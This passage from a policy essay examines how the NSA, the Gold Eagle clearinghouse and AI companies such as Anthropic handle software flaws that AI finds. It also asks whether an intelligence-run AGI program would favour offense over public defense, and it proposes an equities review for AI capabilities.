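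Under the same order, the NSA's director decides when an AI model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". He consults other officials first and uses a classified test that Treasury, the NSA and CISA design together. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out reading these sections as a licensing requirement.

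The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking ability, which is a good reason to give its director this job. But the agency would also want to use models that can hack. A lower threshold would give it early access to more of them, and Mythos took only a few weeks to find thousands of flaws. The order lets a developer put "use" restrictions on what the government does with a model during those 30 days, but it doesn't require any.

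The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked who would run the tests, since CISA has lost a third of its staff and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. If CISA can't contribute much, the NSA's judgment will carry more weight than the order's list of agencies suggests. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reported that the administration had been debating that spring whether to give intelligence agencies a larger role in assessing AI models.

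### Can the NSA spy with what companies report?

Suppose the company that makes the file server finds the flaw with AI and reports it to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the NSA helps run, while its engineers write a patch. The rival ministry's server will stay vulnerable for weeks, and the NSA's hackers could get in.

The executive order does not forbid this, and a general clause preserves every agency's existing legal authority, which for the NSA includes foreign intelligence. The review board might not see the case, because the 2017 charter exempts flaws that the government learns of from researchers and intends to disclose quickly. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists as open questions which organisations will see the findings and how long the findings will stay with participants.

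The strongest limit is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which makes Gold Eagle possible, according to an official who spoke to The Record. The act lets federal agencies use the threat information that companies share with them, including descriptions of flaws, only for listed purposes. These include protecting computers, identifying threats, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes, but not gathering foreign intelligence.

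The limit has gaps. One permitted purpose is identifying the source of a threat, and the NSA could argue that breaking into a foreign hacking group's server serves that purpose. A flaw that a researcher sends to the Carnegie Mellon center may not count as information shared under the act. The act was also due to expire in September 2026, and if Congress let it lapse, the limit would still cover information companies had already shared, but not later reports.

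Officials told The Record that they were building a way to share flaws without exposing them, but their public accounts of the launch left out any promise that intelligence agencies would not use the reports. A one-sentence promise would be easy to add, and without it companies may keep their most serious findings to themselves.

Gold Eagle is still very different from China's system, which requires companies to report flaws to a ministry whose partners include a spy agency. American companies can decline to take part, and many would stop reporting if they learned that the NSA had used a report for spying. The agency also has plenty of its own ways to find flaws. These two facts probably restrain it more than the statute does.

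### Companies that decide when to disclose

AI companies now make many of the choices that the review board used to make. ChinaTalk described Glasswing as an attempt to build a private version of the VEP. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the company's rules for flaws it finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software it has permission to examine. The company normally publishes a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch. The rules don't allow it to keep a flaw for use, and a hospital would prefer them to the VEP charter, which sets no final date for disclosure.

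But in November the company had roughly 30,000 findings that it had not yet reported, many of which nobody had checked by hand. By comparison, Healey estimated that the US government's stockpile was in the dozens. Most of Anthropic's findings are probably minor and come without an exploit, but a thief with a similar model could sort through them quickly. The theft risk that Moussouris raised about Gold Eagle also applies here.

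Anthropic's interests are mixed. It wants software makers to trust it, it benefits from finding impressive numbers of flaws, and it reportedly has engineers inside a spy agency. It wouldn't need to give the NSA any secrets, since the agency could run the same model on the same open-source code.

The government could copy Anthropic's practice of publishing a hash for each finding, a short code calculated from the details that nobody can reverse to reveal the flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a public ledger that lists the hashes and whether the company has disclosed the flaw behind each one. Once the details are public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company already had them. If the NSA did this for the flaws it retains, outsiders could eventually measure how long it had kept each one before reporting it. The system depends on prompt entries, and Garrity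 found that Anthropic had updated its ledger only in occasional batches, which made the dates misleading. Intelligence officials would also object to revealing the size of the stockpile.

### The proposal to move beyond the VEP

In *After the Flood*, published in September 2026, Healey and Daniel argue that the government must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI will soon find so many. They recall that part of the pressure to disclose came from the NSA's own hackers, who thought some flaws were too dangerous to keep. This counters the picture of hackers as always wanting secrecy, and it fits the former employees' accounts of EternalBlue.

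Daniel told AFP that he expects a flood of flaws, patches and other fixes that vary widely in importance, and that he wants better ways to sort them. He hopes that after a few years developers will use AI to check software before they release it, and new programs will have fewer flaws.

The White House could let agencies disclose AI-found flaws without review and reserve the board for the ones they want to keep. This would not require a new law. In the example of 5,000 flaws, the board would see 450 a year, or about 38 a month. At ten minutes each, the monthly reviews would take a little over six hours, which is a long but possible day for senior officials. A shorter limit on retention, such as 30 or 90 days instead of a yearly review, would also suit flaws that others are likely to find soon.

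Someone would still have to fix the other 4,550. Officials who agree with Joyce that full disclosure is "unilateral disarmament" would add that foreign spies with the same models will not follow American deadlines. But as models spread, rivals can increasingly find the same flaws that an agency finds easily, so the agency gives up less by reporting them. The disagreement is likely to narrow to the few flaws that the best models miss, and to who gets those models first.

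## Would an intelligence-run AGI program favor offensive capabilities?

The NSA has so far used AI models that companies built. A government could instead start its own program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and give an intelligence agency a role. The agency might own the program, employing the researchers and running the computers. It might oversee a private company's work and decide who could use the result. Or it might only be the first customer, receiving each new system before anyone responsible for hospitals. In each case the worry is that the program would devote more of its ability to breaking into systems, and less to protecting the public, than the country's interests justify.

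### Is there such a program?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly identified an AGI program owned by an intelligence agency. A secret one is possible, but it would be hard to hide because it would need huge amounts of electricity, scarce chips, and well-known researchers who would suddenly stop publishing.

American agencies mostly buy access instead. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies and to build high-security computing centers that can run future systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The published summary covers running AI systems and doesn't mention training new ones. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or modify a system the military depends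 on without prior approval. A company that objects to how an agency uses its model might therefore struggle to withdraw it.

The Department of Energy runs the government's own large AI project, the Genesis Mission. Trump launched it in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one research platform, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). Some of those laboratories design nuclear weapons, but no spy agency runs the project.

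Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October will not work as a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes. Under its charter, the force is to review the risks of AI and the ways companies report breaches, and to recommend improvements under existing law, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to the announcement in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The name follows Trump's 29 September order that federal agencies call AI "Super Intelligence", reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump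 issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the force adopted that charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock. The deadline is around 12 February 2027. Members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, likewise described a force trying to get companies to behave responsibly under current law. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). On 3 December members of the force met six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September. The companies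 agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

This work is mostly protective, but it covers the AI companies' conduct, not how spy agencies use AI. If the government later put the force in charge of building AGI, who leads it would matter more. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and their budget, and none of the four leaders runs an agency that protects hospitals or other civilian networks. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, helps Clayton run the group working on the accord, but he isn't one of the four.

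### Who has proposed one, and for what?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to join it and the core researchers to move to a secure site. He thought private companies could not keep the work from Chinese spies without government help, and that the leader in AI would have a decisive military advantage. He did not call for the NSA to run the project, but it would depend heavily on the security services.

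His plan provides for protective uses mainly through diplomacy. The United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that agreed not to build it, and would promise not to use it against them. These commitments to foreign governments would not give anyone inside the project the job of repairing a hospital's software.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. The recommendation did not name an agency to run the program or a protective purpose for it. The priority rating could slow protective work elsewhere, because suppliers must fill orders with that rating first. A company scanning public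 software for flaws, for example, might wait longer for chips.

The Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent for the idea that civilian ownership would keep an AGI program from favoring offense. Congress moved the atomic program from the Army to a civilian commission at the start of 1947. Over the next three years the American stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs to about 300, while the country's first full-scale nuclear power station started up only at the end of 1957. The commission put weapons first because the president and the military still wanted them.

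Critics of a national AGI project have mostly raised other dangers. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the existing efforts was probably a bad idea, because a single project would concentrate power and might be no more secure, since it would be a more tempting target. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would notice such a project and try to sabotage it. They proposed deterrence instead, in which each country can disrupt any rival's bid for dominance, by cyberattack if necessary. A government that followed their advice would have a new reason to maintain secret access to foreign networks.

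### The argument from the NSA's record

The case for expecting a tilt toward offense runs as follows.

1. Managers can show the results of offense more easily than the results of protection.
2. Secrecy hides the cost of neglecting protection.
3. Spies and military commanders are first in line to use what the program builds.
4. People outside the program bear most of the losses.
5. So the program will do less protective work than the country would want, even if its staff value protection.

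AI might weaken the claim about visible results, because a system that can attack a network can also test one. Without such a system, an agency that got flaws patched would need decades of break-in records to prove that hospitals were safer. Suppose the system breaks into a copy of a hospital's network in 300 of 1,000 attempts before a round of repairs, and in 240 of 1,000 afterwards. If the attempts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 400 comparisons. The program could show the president the drop the same week. The test would measure only how well the hospital resists the program's own system, which may attack differently from a criminal gang, and someone would have to ask for it.

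AGI could presumably help design vaccines or spot a failing power grid, but protective uses outside computing would be harder to promote at the NSA than network security. The agency's defensive staff argue for network security when it sets priorities, but it has no public health mission, and nobody there has the job of arguing for vaccines.

The hidden harm from secrecy looks worse for AI than for software flaws because it would be harder to trace. After the NSA's EternalBlue tool was stolen, researchers could match it to the code that locked British hospitals' computers. If criminals enter a hospital through a flaw that the program's AI could have found but never looked for, the attack leaves no evidence that the program chose not to look. To detect that choice, auditors would have to know what the system could have done with the same computing time.

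Events in 2026 mostly support the claim about who comes first. The NSA reportedly had Anthropic's Mythos model weeks before CISA had full access. Under the June executive order on AI security, developers can also ask whether a model still in development is likely to count as a frontier model, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The NSA makes that judgment, so it may learn of new abilities well before release. But the military is a large customer for defense as well as attack, and it would want an AGI program to secure its own networks. That helps the public when the military uses the same software.

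Outsiders bore the losses in most past cases, but an AGI program would get far more attention from the president and Congress than one Windows flaw did. Politicians answer for damage to the whole economy, so they might insist on protective work that an agency would neglect. They could also push an agency away from protection, as President Reagan and the budget committees did when they pressed the Forest Service to cut more timber. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", but that comment was about the race with other countries and gives little guidance on what an agency should do with a lead.

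The argument therefore supports expecting some tilt toward offense, but not an enormous one, and its size can't be estimated precisely. Most of the evidence comes from one agency's decisions about one kind of secret, software flaws, and AGI differs from a software flaw in an important way.

### One system can do both jobs

A software flaw stops being useful to spies once their targets install the patch, but an AI system remains useful to them when defenders use it too. The same system can search a rival ministry's network for weaknesses and repair hospital software. The agency's offensive and defensive sides would compete over computing time, permission to use the system, and how much of its work to keep secret.

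Suppose the AGI program's computers can do 100 jobs a year. Each job either gets the agency into one foreign target or finds and repairs the flaws in one widely used piece of software. The best target is worth $50 million to the country, and each one after that is worth $500,000 less than the one before. Likewise, the most valuable repair prevents $50 million of damage, and each one after that prevents $500,000 less. The country does best with 50 targets and 50 repairs.

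Now suppose managers count only a quarter of the damage the repairs prevent, because that is the share that would fall on the government. They add targets until the next one is worth less to them than the next repair, and end up with 80 targets and 20 repairs. The country gets 12% less value than it could have, and 30 programs stay unrepaired.

| Jobs the computers can do in a year | Best split for the country | Managers' split | Value lost |
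|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 targets, 25 repairs | 50 targets, no repairs | 14% |
| 100 | 50 targets, 50 repairs | 80 targets, 20 repairs | 12% |
| 150 | 75 targets, 75 repairs | 90 targets, 60 repairs | 2% |
| 200 | 100 targets, 100 repairs | 100 targets, 100 repairs | None |

With enough computing, even biased managers run out of targets worth attacking and turn to repairs. The bias does the most harm when computing is scarce, as it probably would be when a government first has AGI, because the earliest systems would be expensive to run. The table is based on a fixed list of targets, but foreign governments would patch their systems and replace their equipment. Operators would then have to break in again, and the demand for offensive work might never run out.

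Restricted access to the system would favor offense. A secret AI system would probably run on classified networks, where spies already work and have the necessary clearances. The volunteers who maintain open-source software don't have that access, and neither do most hospital technicians. Before they could use the system's results, someone would have to review each one, remove anything that revealed details about the system, and send it out. Even a manager who valued offense and defense equally would find that defensive work took longer to deliver.

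### Where the old conflict returns

The agency would have to choose between disclosure and secrecy each time the program's AI found a flaw. If the AI found 20 flaws in the imagined file server and the agency kept only two secret, every hospital that runs the server would still be vulnerable to anyone else who found those two.

A lead in AI would make it easier to justify keeping flaws secret. In the earlier example, secrecy about a single flaw broke even at a 10% yearly chance of losing it, and public AI models could push the chance far above that. But suppose only the program's own system could find the flaw easily, and criminals had a 2% yearly chance of finding it. With another 6% for theft, the expected harm would be about $16 million a year, less than the $20 million the flaw was worth, so the government should keep it secret. That would be a real version of "nobody but us", but only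 while the lead lasted, and officials would have to notice when it ended.

Offense and defense also conflict when a defense would reveal an offensive method, as would have happened if IBM had explained the tables in the DES cipher. An AGI program could easily face the same choice on a larger scale if its system found a new mathematical attack on the encryption that banks use, because warning the banks would also alert every foreign ministry to the attack.

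Something close to this happened in December 2026, when the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption. AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses they had discovered (Sabin 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The agency did not name the companies or the methods at risk. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two newer standards, but independent cryptographers found that it needed far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

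In its own statement, the NSA described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, it said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* treats this as a disagreement, though it also quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who thinks the statements address different questions. Nobody can break most encrypted traffic today, but adversaries are recording it to decrypt later.

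The warning counts in the agency's favor, because it could have said nothing and tried to exploit the weaknesses. But at least one company outside the government already knew of each weakness, so the secret would probably not have lasted. The advice also revealed little, because the agency had for years urged the same upgrade to protect against quantum computers. Leaving out the names protects people who can't switch quickly, but it also keeps the weaknesses usable against anyone who doesn't switch. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

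A weakness in encryption also differs from a software flaw because a patch closes the flaw, while switching to a new cipher does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. If the NSA has years of the rival ministry's encrypted traffic, it can keep working through that archive after everyone upgrades, so a public warning would lose it only future traffic. The public's loss from silence is permanent, since a medical record that a hospital sends during a year of delay stays readable for as long as a foreign service keeps its copy. The case for prompt disclosure should therefore be stronger than it was for EternalBlue.

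Nobody knows what the NSA would have done if its own system had made the discovery and no company had known about it. The agency's record on DES and Dual EC is consistent with either a defensive or an offensive choice.

### Reasons to expect more protection

The best evidence that a military agency can build AI for public defense is the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the contest in 2023 and asked teams to build systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. A federal health research agency helped pay for it because of the risk to hospitals. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The finalists released their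 systems as open-source software, although attackers could adapt them too.

This shows that the Pentagon will sometimes pay for protective AI and give it away. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence agency, because DARPA doesn't collect foreign intelligence and has no operators who rely on unpatched flaws. The contest also gave more points for patching a flaw than for finding one, which made defensive work easy to measure and rewarded it. That is roughly the remedy that follows from the theory of neglected tasks.

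DARPA offered only about $30 million in prizes over two years, while the leaked 2013 budget gave $652 million to GENIE, the NSA's hacking program. The June executive order, as published on the White House website, directed budget officials to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools to detect flaws, but it set no amount.

Another reason for optimism is that American hospitals, banks and government offices use the same software as everyone else, so a president who thought carefully about AGI would want much of its early work to go into repairing that software. But these institutions also relied on Windows in 2012, and the NSA kept its EternalBlue exploit secret anyway.

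Private laboratories probably offer a stronger safeguard. As long as companies have models nearly as good as the government's, they can find and report many of the flaws an agency would rather keep secret, so an agency that neglected protection would do less damage. The companies also brought the encryption weaknesses to the government, and Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others then promised to help organisations upgrade, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. But the project Aschenbrenner expected would absorb the leading companies, removing this safeguard when the public most needed it.

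The most serious reply is that secrecy is necessary because a rival government could copy any published methods and might use them against the same hospitals. This is a good reason to guard the AI system itself, since a thief could use it to keep finding new flaws, whereas the thief who took the NSA's tools got only a fixed collection. It is a much weaker reason to withhold patches, which reveal the flaws they fix but very little about the system that found them. Anthropic, for example, reported thousands of flaws while keeping Mythos Preview from the public. Some results do reveal a method, such as an unexpected change to a cipher, and a rival could roughly judge the program's capability from a sudden wave of expert patches.

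The case for keeping software flaws secret depends on how good the rival's AI is. A rival with equally good AI can already find the flaws, so secrecy mainly leaves targets such as hospitals exposed. A rival that is far behind would learn something from the patches and fix some of the flaws that American spies use. Both governments will tend to misjudge the gap, because each is guessing about the other's secret program.

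### An equities review for AI capabilities

The government could extend its review of software flaws to the capabilities of its AI systems. There seems to be no detailed published proposal for reviewing capabilities that a government builds itself. The closest work covers AI built by companies. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes that AI developers report dangerous new abilities to a government clearinghouse, which would alert the agencies able to prepare defenses. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the same institute, argues for giving defenders earlier or better access to AI with hacking skills.

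Both would help, but in O'Brien's scheme information flows from companies to the government. Stan says the Pentagon's technology chief is building a system for the Super Intelligence Force in which information would flow the same way, and which should give early warning of breaches and other trouble at the companies. A review for a government program would have to make its officials answer to people outside the program.

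Such a review would need something definite to consider, because skill at breaking into servers is a matter of degree, unlike a single flaw that officials can describe on a form. The review could start at set events, such as when the system passes a test of hacking skill, finds a new type of attack, or produces a tool that could protect the public.

By default, the program could release protective results, such as patches, warnings and defensive tools, unless officials showed an overriding reason to withhold them. It could still keep the AI system and the methods for building it secret, which would address most of the worry about rivals.

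A deadline would matter more for AI than for flaws, because a lead in AI might disappear within months. The current charter reviews a retained flaw once a year. Officials could set a limit of 90 days, the period after which Anthropic normally publishes a flaw, and renew it only if staff showed that the strongest public models still could not find the same thing.

Whoever decides what to do with the flaws the program finds should have no use for the offensive results. That rules out the agency running the program, and probably the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agency. The White House now chairs the review of flaws, but presidents also want intelligence. CISA or a health official would therefore need a vote and some way to check the program's claims. A small share of the computing time would be enough, because a defender who doubted that a flaw was hard to find could run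 the system to check.

Having an outsider decide would also guard against misuse at home. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few officials with exclusive access to powerful AI, including its hacking abilities, could use it to seize power. Officials outside the program would be more likely to notice such plans if they could see what the system was doing.

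An AGI program could publish counts of its work more easily than agencies have published counts of software flaws, because computers log their work. The program could report the share of computing time it spent on offense, on defending the government's own networks and on defending public software, without naming a target. It would have to report the three separately, because otherwise an agency that secured only its own offices could report that work as defense. Staff could still mislabel jobs, so inspectors would need to read a sample of the logs.

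Reserving a minimum share of jobs for public software might work better than debating every job. In the example with 100 jobs, a rule reserving 40 would give 60 targets and 40 repairs, and the country would lose only about 1% of the possible value, compared with 12% under the managers' split. The rule doesn't have to be exactly right to remove most of the harm. But an agency could still ask to keep a flaw it found on time reserved for defense, so those flaws would need the review as well.
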